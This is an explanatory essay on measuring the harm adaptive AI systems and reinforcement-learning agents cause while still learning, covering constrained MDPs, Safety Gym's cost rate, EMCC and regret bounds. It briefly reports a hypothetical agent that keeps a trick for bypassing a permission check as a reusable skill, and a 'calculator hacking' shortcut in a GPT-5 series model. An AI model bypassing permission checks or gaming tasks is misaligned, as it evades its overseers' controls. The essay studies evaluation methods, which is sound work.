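# Measuring the harm an AI system does while it is still adapting

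## What is missed when only the finished system is measured

An adaptive AI system is one whose behaviour keeps changing after people start using it. The European Union's AI Act calls this property "adaptiveness". The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) describe it as a capacity for self-learning that lets behaviour change during use, so that the same input may later produce a different result. The adaptation period is the period of use during which behaviour is still changing, and for some systems it never ends.

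Developers and government testers mostly judge safety by snapshot evaluation, which tests the system as it stands at one moment, usually just before release. They test a checkpoint, one saved version of the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds). As Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues describe in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, evaluators usually run benchmarks and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) on the released checkpoint, then assume the results hold for every user at every later date. That assumption is sound only while nothing changes. Once something changes, harm that occurs between two tests appears in neither result, and a system can get a good final score even if it did most of its damage earlier.

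### Four ways behaviour changes after release

The most direct way for a system to change after release is for its weights to update in response to live feedback. *Position* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026) gives the example of the ride-hailing company Lyft, which in 2021 deployed an algorithm that matched drivers to riders and updated itself based on how each match turned out. General-purpose chat models do not yet routinely learn like this. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2026), in *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, describes a hypothetical one that does, a coding assistant called CodeBot. Users sometimes push back when CodeBot refuses a request, and most of them have legitimate reasons. Over thousands of conversations, CodeBot comes to refuse less often. The refusal test it passed before release then no longer describes its behavior, even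 though nobody attacked it.

An agent can also accumulate memory and tools while its weights stay fixed. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) compares two coding agents that come across the same trick for getting around a permission check. One uses the trick and retains nothing, while the other stores it as a reusable skill, earns a high task score and applies it again in later jobs. Testing the weights alone would not distinguish the two agents. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) adds that a provider cannot distinguish drift from ordinary random variation unless it keeps versioned records of memory and tools.

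A third route is the release of successive versions. Each version is frozen while it is in service, but the service changes with each release. Pacchiardi and colleagues don't count this as continual learning, because the developer makes every change deliberately. It still belongs in a measure of harm to users, because users are exposed to the whole series. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tried to forecast how each new version in OpenAI's GPT-5 series would behave. They took real conversations with the previous version, had the new one write the next reply and graded the results. When the rate of a failure later changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, the forecasts got the direction right 84 per cent of the time. But for a shortcut that OpenAI labels "calculator hacking", they predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns with GPT-5.4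 and then found 35.2. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that a company making small updates can judge each one immaterial and so never reassess their combined effect.

Finally, the world can change around a fixed model. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) notes that users alter their behaviour in response to a model's outputs and find new uses for it. Behdin and colleagues demonstrate the effect with a simulated pendulum whose joint slowly rusts. A controller that stopped learning before deployment fails as friction builds up, while one that keeps learning copes. The fixed controller's failure rate changes even though the controller has not adapted, so anyone measuring the effects of adaptation has to separate them from the effects of changes in the world.

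### Cost, threshold and the constrained Markov decision process

Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, has precise terms for harm during learning. The standard way to express a safety limit is with a constrained Markov decision process.

Take a robot that carries plates in a restaurant. The state is everything relevant about the present moment: where the robot, the tables and the diners are, and what is on the tray. The actions are to move, turn or stop. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action, whatever came before. A policy is the robot's rule for choosing actions, and an episode is one evening's service. The robot earns a reward of one point for each dish it delivers. The constrained version adds a cost, which is a number recorded for each unsafe event and kept apart from the reward: here, one point for each bump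 into a person. The designer then sets a threshold, the highest expected cost per episode that is acceptable, say half a bump per evening. If J_r(π) is the expected reward of policy π over an episode, J_c(π) its expected cost and d the threshold, the problem is:

maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

A threshold on bumps states the requirement directly. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, argues that a designer who subtracts points for bumps instead has to guess how much a bump should count against a dish. The robot learns to bump into things anyway if the penalty is too small, and may learn nothing useful if it is too large. The designer can't check the guess before training.

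However, the inequality applies to a single policy, and a robot goes through many as it learns. Suppose it averages four bumps an evening for its first 30 evenings and 0.4 from then on. Its final policy meets the limit, but measuring only that policy leaves out the 120 bumps from the first 30 evenings. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that the framework identifies the acceptable policies but does not provide a way to evaluate safety during learning. According to *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes* (2023), some learning methods do not guarantee that the constraint is met until the algorithm has converged.

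Two further quantities describe what happens during learning. Violation is the amount by which cost exceeds the threshold in an episode, so an evening with four bumps has a violation of 3.5. Regret is the learner's total shortfall against the best allowed policy over its whole run. If that policy would deliver 200 dishes in an evening and the robot delivers 150, the evening adds 50 to its regret. *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (2020) allows violations during learning, provided their running total grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so the average violation per episode approaches zero.

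Robotics researchers have proposed similar measures for robots already in service. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026), a survey, defines "transient cost" as the total usefulness a robot loses, summed over every step between a disruptive change and its recovery. The survey also proposes measuring the share of steps on which the robot violates a protected safety constraint. Calculating either measure requires a record of the whole period.

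### Two assistants with the same final score

Suppose two chat assistants each handle 10 million conversations a week. This is their exposure, the amount of use a given version of a system gets, measured in people, conversations or hours. Assistant A starts at 64 serious failures per million conversations and halves its rate every week, reaching 1 per million in the seventh. Assistant B stays at 2 per million for six weeks and also reaches 1 in the seventh.

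Systems A and B have the same failure rate when measured only in week seven. Over all seven weeks, A's weekly rates add up to 127 failures per million conversations, and B's add up to 13. At 10 million conversations a week, that is 1,270 failures for A and 130 for B.

A test of 10,000 ordinary conversations on release day would find 0.64 failures in A on average, and slightly more than half of such tests would find none. A larger or better-targeted test could reveal the difference in starting rates, but not how long A would take to improve.

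How much worse A is depends on the measure:

| Measure over seven weeks | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Rate in week seven, per million | 1 | 1 |
| Total failures | 1,270 | 130 |
| Average rate, per million | 18.1 | 1.9 |
| Failures above a limit of 10 per million | 820 | 0 |
| Weighted total, if each B failure does ten times the damage | 1,270 | 1,300 |
| Against a copy frozen at its starting rate | 3,210 fewer | 10 fewer |
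| Against a system at 1 per million throughout | 1,200 more | 60 more |

### The choices behind any measure

A total measures how much harm occurred, but it rises with use. Gong and colleagues warn that more incidents may simply reflect more opportunities for failure. A rate corrects for use, but an average rate can hide early failures as later, safer use is added. If both assistants run for a full year at their week-seven rates, A's average falls from 18.1 to 3.3 per million, although all the early failures still happened. Ray and colleagues, who prefer a rate averaged over the whole of training, concede that a long run can dilute a bad start. It makes sense to report the total, the exposure and the weekly rates together.

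Counting only the excess over a limit suits cases where a regulator has already decided how much harm to tolerate. With a limit of 10 per million, B has no excess, so the count omits its 130 failures. Ray and colleagues count all costs instead, reasoning that equal costs usually carry equal risk whether or not they fall above the limit. An excess count also needs a rule for whether weeks below the limit can offset weeks above it. If A's last four weeks could offset its first three, its excess would shrink from 820 to 570. *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism* (2024) describes this kind of cancellation.

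A plain count of failures also ignores severity, giving a rude answer and a dangerous drug dose the same weight. The AI Act, in the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. In the table, a tenfold weight on B's failures is enough to reverse the order of the two assistants. Such weights are easy to dispute, so Gong and colleagues recommend measuring different harms separately unless there is an explicit rule for combining them.

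The choice of baseline has the largest effect on how good A looks. A frozen copy is the same system with adaptation switched off, run alongside the original. A looks very good against its frozen copy, which would have kept failing 64 times per million. Gong and colleagues use this comparison to estimate what adaptation causes. Both copies start from matched conditions, one has a named channel of updating switched off, and the same outside evaluator scores both. This is a good way to separate the effects of adaptation from changes in the world, but it is a poor test of whether A was fit to release, because a system that starts out worse gets more credit for improving.

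Developers more often compare a new version with the previous one. In an A/B test, they randomly assign users to the new or the old version, so a difference in failures is unlikely to come from a difference in users. This comparison shows whether the update made things worse, but not whether the old version was acceptable.

### When early harm might be worth it

A defender of assistant A could reply that the early failures were necessary to make the system safer later. This reply has some merit. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) observes that an agent must fail a few times if it trains purely online and its only safety signal is whether a failure has just happened. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a long-running model revealed failures that pre-deployment evaluations had missed. The company paused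 access, built new evaluations from those failures and added monitoring before restoring limited access. Behdin and colleagues also argue that freezing a system does not ensure its safety, because a fixed policy can become unsafe as its surroundings change.

By week seven, A has caused 1,140 more failures than B and is no safer, so any benefit must come later. If A stops failing entirely from week eight while B stays at 1 per million, A has 10 fewer failures a week than B, and its total matches B's after another 114 weeks, more than two years. If A improves only to 0.5 per million, that takes 228 weeks. Anyone who accepts the early failures for the sake of later safety would need to know how large the later gain is, how long it will last, whether the early failures were reversible, and whether the people who suffered them had any say.

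They would also need to know whether A had to learn on so many people. Suppose A had handled only 1 per cent of the conversations for six weeks, with B taking the rest, and A had taken over in week seven. The two together would have caused about 141 failures, against 130 for B alone. The extra failures from A's learning would have fallen from 1,140 to about 11, provided A could learn as quickly from a hundredth of the traffic. A developer who has not tested whether it could do so cannot say whether the other 1,130 or so failures were needed for A to learn.

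## Safety Gym: counting unsafe events over the whole of training

Harm during learning is easier to measure in simulation than in real use, because researchers can record every unsafe step the agent takes. Until 2019 they had no agreed way to report it. Some compared learning curves by eye and preferred the method with fewer or smaller spikes above the limit. Others counted how often an agent entered a bad state over the whole of training. In 2019, Ray and colleagues proposed a standard measure as part of Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks they built at OpenAI. They wanted the measure to cover everything the agent did while learning, not only its behaviour in separate tests.

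### Robots, tasks and hazards

Safety Gym has three robots. Point moves on a flat surface, with one control for turning and one for driving. Car has two wheels that it must drive separately to steer. Doggo walks on four legs, each with three controls. Each robot can attempt three tasks: reach a series of goal positions, press whichever button is highlighted, or push a box to a goal.

On the way, the robot has to avoid several kinds of object. Circles on the floor mark dangerous areas but don't block the robot. Vases are fragile and move when the robot touches them, pillars are fixed, and "gremlins" move around on their own. In the button task, pressing the wrong button is also unsafe. The layout changes at random at the start of every episode, so an agent can't succeed by memorising a route.

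Each of the nine combinations of robot and task has three difficulty levels. The lowest level has no unsafe objects and lets researchers check that an algorithm can learn the task. The other two levels make up the 18 constrained environments.

In the experiments, a step counts as 1 if the robot does anything unsafe during it and 0 otherwise. Touching two vases at once therefore counts as 1, while sitting in a danger area for 50 steps counts as 50. All kinds of unsafe contact count equally. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, and Ray and colleagues set the threshold at 25 unsafe steps per episode. They trained Point and Car for 10 million steps, or 10,000 episodes, and Doggo for 100 million steps.

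### Cost rate

Two of the three Safety Gym metrics describe the final policy: its average return (the reward it collects in an episode) and whether its average cost stays within the threshold. The third metric, cost rate, covers the whole training run:

cost rate (ρ_c) = sum of all costs during training ÷ total number of steps taken

Ray and colleagues call this choice "nonobvious and potentially controversial" and defend it against two alternatives. They prefer a cost rate to the total cost because they find a rate more intuitive and because it allows comparison between runs of different lengths. They reject adding up only the cost above the threshold because equal costs usually carry equal risk. A cost rate is also easy to interpret, since a lower one means that fewer unsafe things happened per step.

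Cost rate also has a simple link to the threshold. If T is the average length of an episode and d the threshold, the average training episode met the limit when

ρ_c × T ≤ d

With 1,000-step episodes and a threshold of 25, the target is a cost rate of 0.025 or less. This is fairly loose, since it permits 250,000 unsafe steps over 10 million steps, and they can fall anywhere in the run.

Ray and colleagues admit two weaknesses that follow from this. The first is that a long run dilutes a bad start. Suppose a robot takes 100 unsafe steps per episode for its first 1,000 episodes and 10 per episode from then on. After 2,000 episodes its cost rate is 0.055, more than twice the target. After 10,000 episodes the rate has fallen to 0.019, which is within the target, even though the robot took 100,000 unsafe steps in the first 1,000 episodes.

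The second weakness is that cost rate doesn't reveal oscillation. An agent that alternates between 0 and 50 unsafe steps per episode has the same cost rate as one that takes 25 every time, and Ray and colleagues consider the unstable agent clearly worse. Oscillation is common in practice. Many safe learning methods are "Lagrangian": they subtract a penalty for cost from the reward, raising the penalty's weight while the agent's cost exceeds the threshold and lowering it while the cost is below. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) explains that the weight lags behind the agent's behaviour. The agent acts unsafely while the weight is still too small, then becomes overcautious once it has grown too large.

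Ray and colleagues' method of ranking agents has a further limitation. Any agent whose policy exceeds the cost limit ranks below every agent whose policy meets it. Cost rate only matters between agents that meet the limit and have trained for the same number of steps. Of two such agents, one is better if it has a higher return or a lower cost rate and is no worse on the other measure. So even in the benchmark that introduced cost rate, an agent that did little harm in training but narrowly exceeded the limit at the end would rank below one that did a great deal of harm in training but ended up meeting the limit.

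### What the first results showed

Ray and colleagues tested five algorithms. PPO and TRPO are general-purpose learning methods that here ignored cost entirely. PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian add the adjustable penalty. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) tries to keep the agent within the limit throughout training, by solving for a safe change of policy at every update. The table gives averages over all 18 constrained environments for the other four algorithms, with PPO set to 1 on every measure:

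| Algorithm | Final violation | Cost rate over training | Final return |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.026 | 0.245 | 0.24 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.018 | 0.265 | 0.331 |
| CPO | 0.593 | 0.646 | 0.784 |
| TRPO | 1.132 | 1.004 | 1.094 |

At the end of training, PPO-Lagrangian's excess over the threshold was 2.6 per cent of PPO's. Over the whole of training, its rate of unsafe steps was 24.5 per cent of PPO's. Someone who saw only the final violation would think that the penalty had removed nearly all the harm, when about a quarter of it remained.

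It would be wrong, however, to divide 0.245 by 0.026 and conclude that PPO-Lagrangian was nine times as dangerous during training as at the end. The two columns use different scales:

normalised violation = max(0, final cost − d) ÷ (PPO's final cost − d)

normalised cost rate = cost rate ÷ PPO's cost rate

The normalised violation subtracts the threshold, but the normalised cost rate does not. If PPO takes 100 unsafe steps in every episode of an environment, an agent that takes exactly 25 in every episode has a normalised violation of 0 and a normalised cost rate of 0.25. PPO-Lagrangian's cost rate of 0.245 could therefore include a lot of harm above the limit early in training, or very little. Determining which requires the unnormalised learning curves for each environment.

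CPO's final policies had 59 per cent of PPO's excess, and it took unsafe steps at 65 per cent of PPO's rate over training, so it was unsafe both while learning and afterwards. Its cost rate was 2.6 times that of PPO-Lagrangian, even though CPO is designed to respect the limit at every update. This suggests that unsafe events should be counted even when a method is designed to prevent them. Ray and colleagues attribute the result to approximation errors and note that it contradicts the original CPO paper, which Achiam had led.

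The two Lagrangian methods also rank differently on the two measures, with TRPO-Lagrangian lower on final violation and PPO-Lagrangian lower on cost rate. The gaps are small and come from three runs per environment, so I would not rely on them much, but they show that the choice of measure can change which algorithm appears safer.

Both safety measures should be read alongside the return, because a robot that barely gets anywhere will run into few objects. On the Doggo tasks, PPO-Lagrangian had a low normalised violation (0.021) and a low cost rate (0.218), but its return was 0.0, so it had not learned to do the task.

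### Measuring how long each violation lasts

Cost rate counts 50 brief contacts and one 50-step contact as equal harm. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, argue that the long contact is usually worse. Their example is two paths with similar total cost, one with eight unsafe steps in a row and the other with at most three in a row. They also think short contacts teach the agent more, because these occur along the boundary between safe and unsafe areas, which the agent needs to locate.

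Their alternative is the expected maximum number of consecutive cost steps, or EMCC. An algorithm collects experience in batches of one or more episodes, called rollouts. For each episode in a rollout, one finds the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps and divides it by the length of the episode. The highest of these values is the score for the rollout, and EMCC is the average score over many rollouts:

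rollout score = max over its episodes of (longest unsafe run ÷ episode length)

EMCC = average rollout score

If the two example paths each came from a 50-step episode, they would score 0.16 and 0.06. Eckel and colleagues calculate EMCC separately for each third of training, so that safer behaviour late in training can't offset unsafe behaviour early on. In their experiments they also average only the worst 10 per cent of rollouts in each third.

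They tested five algorithms on three existing robot tasks and on Circle2D, a simple environment of their own. In Circle2D, an agent gets more reward the closer it comes to the centre of a circle, but most of the circle is off limits. The best safe route leads into a narrow corridor on the far side. The hardest level has extra gaps in the forbidden region that tempt the agent to stop early. Three of the algorithms did as follows on that level, where the limit was 5 unsafe steps per episode:

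| Algorithm | Cost rate | EMCC, first third | EMCC, last third | Final cost per episode |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CPO | 0.11 | 0.47 | 0.20 | 8.28 |
| WCSAC | 0.11 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.19 | 9.00 |

CPO and WCSAC (a method that plans for bad outcomes rather than average ones) have the same cost rate. But in the last third of training, WCSAC's worst rollouts stayed unsafe for half an episode at a time, compared with a fifth for CPO. Eckel and colleagues conclude that CPO explored more safely. However, CPO's final policy exceeded the cost limit, while WCSAC's had almost no cost, so ranking the methods by final policy would put WCSAC ahead.

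EMCC can mislead. TRPO-Lagrangian had the lowest EMCC of the three but the highest cost rate, because it had learned to take a short route straight through the forbidden region. It broke the limit in every episode, but only briefly. Eckel and colleagues therefore advise reading EMCC together with the cost curve, because if both are flat and the cost is above the limit, the agent has stopped exploring and settled on an unsafe policy.

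I see two other problems with EMCC. It uses duration to measure severity, which makes sense for speeding or standing in a danger zone but less sense for collisions, since hitting ten people for one step each would be far worse than one long scrape along a wall. The score also depends on the number of episodes in a rollout, because the maximum of ten episodes tends to be higher than the value for one. In Circle2D, CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian collected ten episodes at a time and WCSAC only one. This puts CPO at a disadvantage, so the finding about CPO and WCSAC still holds, but other comparisons between methods with different rollout sizes could be misleading.

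EMCC mostly fell during training for the two "on-policy" methods, CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian, which learn only from what the current policy does. This suggests that their most dangerous exploration came early. The other three methods are "off-policy", which means they also learn from stored experience. Their scores showed no clear trend and sometimes rose towards the end.

### How researchers report harm in 2025 and 2026

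Cost rate has not become the standard that Ray and colleagues hoped for. Of four benchmarks that Eckel and colleagues reviewed in 2024, only Safety Gym itself and the later GUARD reported it. The main benchmarks still rank algorithms by the final policy. Many individual papers now report something about training, but they rarely use the same measure.

Safety Gym's successor, Safety-Gymnasium, has more robots and tasks. The software library OmniSafe publishes reference results for it. OmniSafe's *On-Policy Algorithms* page lists each algorithm's reward and cost after 10 million steps but not its cost rate, so readers have to estimate the harm an algorithm did during training from the page's graphs of training curves.

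Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, introduce a much faster benchmark and go further. Their main table still counts "wins", the tasks on which an algorithm's final policy earned the most reward while staying under the limit. By that count an algorithm called P3O comes first, with 8 wins out of 24. An appendix then adds a measure of violation during training for four of the algorithms on the easiest level:

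cumulative violation = average of max(0, episode cost − d) over training ÷ d

P3O ranked first by final policy but had the most violation during training. On a task where a humanoid robot must stay below a speed limit, P3O's average excess was larger than the permitted cost itself. Three of the four algorithms broke the limit at some point while learning this task, though all four met it by the end. Tomilin and colleagues point out that tables of final performance can't show these violations.

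Their measure fixes one of the two weaknesses of cost rate. An agent that alternates between 0 and 50 unsafe steps scores 0.5 with a limit of 25, while one that stays at 25 scores 0. It doesn't fix dilution, because it is still an average over the run. The robot with the bad first 1,000 episodes would score 1.5 after 2,000 episodes and 0.3 after 10,000. The measure also ignores all cost below the limit, which Ray and colleagues objected to.

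Tomilin and colleagues, who used ten training runs per algorithm, also give a reason to treat many published rankings with caution. With three runs, the number that both Safety Gym and the EMCC study used, the margin of error on a final score averaged about 40 per cent of the score. With five runs it was 22 per cent.

In *CSPO*, Belouadah and colleagues rank their new algorithm and others by results over the last 100 epochs (rounds of training). They add two useful measures of safety during training: how often an algorithm exceeds the limit, and how many epochs it takes to get back below it. However, the count of breaches excludes the first 30 per cent of training. This may suit a study of how algorithms recover from later lapses, but it is a bad way to measure total harm. It would count none of the robot's 1,000 bad episodes out of 10,000, and it omits the period in which Eckel and colleagues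 found that on-policy methods, such as CSPO, explore most dangerously.

Other papers also report safety over the whole run. *Skill-based Safe Reinforcement Learning with Risk Planning* (2025) and *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) plot the running total of violations alongside reward. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026) gives the average total cost for each task an agent learns in a changing environment. *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports reward over the last 100 training steps, but also gives the percentage of all policies during training that were safe.

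*Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) plots both a rolling violation rate and a cumulative average. In the cumulative plot, its method is visibly safer than the alternatives early in training, but the curves then move closer together. A reader who saw only the last point would miss most of the difference. Plotting both is an easy way to address dilution, and I think it is better than choosing a single number.

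Some papers count violations at many points in training, but only in test episodes. *CAPSULE* (2026) runs ten evaluation episodes after each update and bases all its results on those. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) requires every policy the agent uses while learning to meet the limit on expected cost, but it also estimates that cost from separate evaluation runs. Ray and colleagues advised against this approach, which tests the agent at intervals and doesn't count the harm it does while collecting its training data.

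The difference matters most for off-policy methods, because they can explore with a bolder policy than the one they are tested on. Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, report both sides for simulated driving. They trained each algorithm for 512,000 steps, counted collisions and departures from the road, and then tested the result on 2,000 drives. The figures below compare their own method, COX-Q, with two others:

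| Algorithm | Overtaking: training | Overtaking: test | Intersection: training | Intersection: test |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ORAC | 3,215 | 100 | 3,589 | 19 |
| CAL | 1,544 | 193 | 739 | 24 |
| COX-Q | 1,665 | 103 | 1,123 | 14 |

In the overtaking scenario, ORAC and COX-Q were almost equally safe in the test, but ORAC had nearly twice as many unsafe events while learning. A table of final safety alone would not have shown this, the main difference between them. ORAC also failed to finish 887 of its 2,000 test drives in time, while COX-Q had no such failures.

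Choosing between CAL and COX-Q is harder, because CAL had fewer unsafe events in training but more in the test. When overtaking, COX-Q had 121 more unsafe events during training and 90 fewer per 2,000 drives afterwards, so it would make up the difference after about 2,700 drives. At the intersection, it had 384 more in training and only 10 fewer per 2,000 drives, so it would need about 77,000 drives. These estimates require counts from both training and testing, and they are rough because Li and colleagues trained each algorithm only once and left out the first 5,120 steps.

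## Regret bounds that do not let safe episodes cancel unsafe ones

Benchmarks measure harm in training runs that have already happened. Theorists try to prove in advance a limit on how much harm a learning algorithm can do in any environment that meets certain assumptions. This limit, called a bound, is a maximum for the total violation over K episodes that holds with high probability. Its usefulness depends partly on how violations are added up.

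### Signed and cancellation-free totals

Let π_k be the policy that the learner uses in episode k, and π* the best policy within the limit. As before, J_r and J_c are a policy's expected reward and cost, and d is the threshold. Theorists track three sums, each running from k = 1 to K:

reward regret = Σ [J_r(π*) − J_r(π_k)]

signed violation = Σ [J_c(π_k) − d]

cancellation-free violation = Σ max(0, J_c(π_k) − d)

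Papers often call signed violation "weak" and cancellation-free violation "strong", "hard" or "positive".

Suppose the threshold is 25 and the expected cost alternates between 45 and 5 for 100 episodes. Each episode at 45 adds 20 to the signed violation and each episode at 5 subtracts 20, so the total is 0 even though the learner exceeds the threshold half the time. The cancellation-free violation counts only the 50 episodes above the threshold and comes to 1,000. Cost rate also hides the oscillation, because it averages the high and low episodes together.

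A bound on cancellation-free violation is also a bound on signed violation, because J_c(π_k) − d is never larger than max(0, J_c(π_k) − d). The reverse doesn't hold. If the alternating costs continue for 10,000 episodes, the signed violation is still 0 but the cancellation-free violation reaches 100,000.

Reward regret allows cancellation too. An unsafe policy can earn more than π* because π* has to respect the limit. If π* delivers 200 dishes an evening and an unsafe robot delivers 230, the evening subtracts 30 from the robot's regret. Some papers therefore apply the same max(0, ·) to regret.

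Signed violation makes sense for costs that offset each other. For example, an advertiser who underspends on Monday can overspend on Tuesday and still keep to the weekly budget. But it doesn't suit crashes, because driving carefully tomorrow doesn't undo a crash today. Signed totals are still in use, though. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) adds up the signed differences and then replaces a negative total with zero, which would give 0 in the alternating example.

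Cancellation-free violation also leaves out some harm. It uses each policy's expected cost, so a policy whose episodes cost 0 or 50 with equal probability adds nothing when the threshold is 25, even though half its episodes cost twice the threshold. When there are several constraints, most of these papers report only the largest of the separate totals, so a violation of 100 on each of five constraints gives the same result as a violation of 100 on just one.

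### Why primal-dual methods oscillate

The distinction between the two totals comes from *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, by Yonathan Efroni, Shie Mannor and Matteo Pirotta. They analysed four learning algorithms but could prove bounds that do not let safe episodes cancel unsafe ones for only two.

Before every episode, those two algorithms solve a linear program, an optimisation problem with linear equations and inequalities. They keep a range of plausible values for each unknown cost and outcome probability, and choose the best policy that would meet the limit if the true values were at the favourable end of those ranges. The policy may therefore break the limit, but only where the estimates are still poor. The excess in each episode is no larger than that episode's estimation error, so the proof does not rely on safe episodes to offset unsafe ones. After n visits to a situation,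 the uncertainty about it is roughly proportional to 1/√n. Adding up 1/√k over K episodes gives about 2√K, so the total excess grows as √K. The only assumption about safety is that some policy meets the limit.

The drawback is the amount of computation. In a problem with 1,000 states, 10 actions and 100 steps per episode, the larger of the two linear programs has about a billion variables.

The other two algorithms are Lagrangian, like two of those tested in Safety Gym. In symbols, the penalised reward is:

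L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d)

The algorithm chooses the policy to make L large and adjusts the penalty weight λ to make L small. A "primal-dual" method changes both a little in each episode, which takes far less computation than solving a linear program. A "dual" method finds the best policy for the current weight and then adjusts the weight. Efroni and colleagues proved that signed violation grows as √K for these methods, assuming that some policy stays strictly below the limit (Slater's condition). They left open whether Lagrangian methods could have cancellation-free bounds, and believed that the difficulty came from the methods and not just from the proofs.

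The difficulty is the lag between the penalty weight and the policy, which makes both keep overshooting:

1. The weight starts at zero, so the policy pursues reward and its cost rises above the threshold.
2. Each unsafe episode increases the weight in proportion to the excess. Once the weight passes the right value, the policy starts to reduce its cost.
3. The weight keeps growing for as long as the cost is above the threshold. By the time the cost has come down to the threshold, the weight is at its highest, so the policy keeps reducing its cost and becomes overcautious.
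4. The weight now falls, but the policy remains below the threshold until well after the weight has dropped under the right value. The cost then rises above the threshold and the cycle repeats.

A small model shows why the cycle doesn't die out. Let x be how far the policy's cost is above the threshold and y how far the weight is above its right value, in suitable units. With a step size of 0.1, the updates are:

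new x = x − 0.1y

new y = y + 0.1x

Each update multiplies x² + y² by 1.01, so the pair circles the right answer and drifts slowly outwards. A smaller step size slows the circling but never brings the pair closer. In a real algorithm, the costs and the weight have upper limits, so the drift eventually stops, but the circling can continue. The average cost over many cycles is about right, which is why theorists could bound the signed violation.

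### How theorists removed the cancellation

Müller, Ramponi and colleagues gave the first partial answer in *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2023). Their dual method uses an "augmented" Lagrangian, whose penalty includes the square of the excess and so gets steeper as the policy moves further above the limit. They proved that cancellation-free violation grows as √K, the same rate as for linear programs.

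Their method needs more than Slater's condition. The designer must already have a strictly safe policy and know a lower bound on its safety margin. The algorithm uses this policy for an initial period to learn about the environment, and only then explores. Such a policy is sometimes available, as in Müller and colleagues' example of a racing car that must stay on the track, where the starting policy can drive as slowly as the designer likes. The initial period causes no violations but loses reward. Its length grows with the inverse square of the margin, so halving the margin makes it about four times as long.

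Computation is also a problem because the theorem's settings require increasingly precise solutions as the episodes go on. The number of smaller planning problems that is enough to guarantee this precision grows with the fifth power of the episode number.

*Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024) then proved the first such bound for an efficient primal-dual method, without needing a safe policy to start from. The method adds two regularisation terms to the Lagrangian. One rewards the policy for being random, which prevents extreme changes, and the other pulls the penalty weight towards zero.

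In the small model, regularisation of strength 0.5 shrinks both numbers by 5 per cent at each step:

new x = 0.95x − 0.1y

new y = 0.95y + 0.1x

Each update now multiplies x² + y² by 0.9125, so the method spirals inwards instead of circling. After 50 steps, the distance from the resting point is about a tenth of what it was.

However, regularisation moves the resting point slightly away from the original problem's solution, because it favours random policies and small penalties. Weaker regularisation reduces this error but damps the oscillation more slowly. Müller and colleagues balance the two by setting the regularisation strength to K^(−1/7) and letting the maximum penalty weight grow as K^(1/14). The error per episode includes the product of these, K^(−1/14), which adds up over K episodes to K^(13/14), or about K^0.93, the rate in their theorem. The theorem assumes Slater's condition,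 and the settings it uses depend on the size of the safety margin.

Müller and colleagues also tested the ordinary primal-dual method and the regularised one on small random problems with five states, five actions and five steps per episode. The ordinary method kept breaking the limit, and changing its learning rate altered how fast it oscillated but not by how much. With regularisation, the oscillations died down. The ordinary method still looked better when measured by signed totals, which let safe episodes cancel unsafe ones, but it looked worse when cancellation was not allowed. One limitation is that they deliberately made reward and safety conflict, since there would otherwise be little oscillation to study. Another is that they chose the settings by trial, because the theorem's own settings would need many episodes to show a benefit.

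Later in 2024, Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues improved the primal-dual rate to √K in *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization*. Their penalty weight is zero if the current policy appears to meet the limit and a large fixed number if it doesn't, so it carries over no credit from earlier safe episodes. The designer has to supply the safety margin, which determines that number.

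The table compares these results, leaving out factors other than the number of episodes:

| Year | Source and method | Violation bounded | Growth | Safe policy required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, linear programs | Cancellation-free | √K | One that meets the limit exists |
| 2020 | *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, Lagrangian | Signed | √K | A strictly safe one exists |
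| 2023 | Müller and colleagues, augmented Lagrangian | Cancellation-free | √K | The designer has a strictly safe one |
| 2024 | Müller and colleagues, regularised primal-dual | Cancellation-free | K^0.93 | A strictly safe one exists |
| 2024 | Stradi and colleagues, two-value penalty | Cancellation-free | √K | A strictly safe one exists, with known margin |

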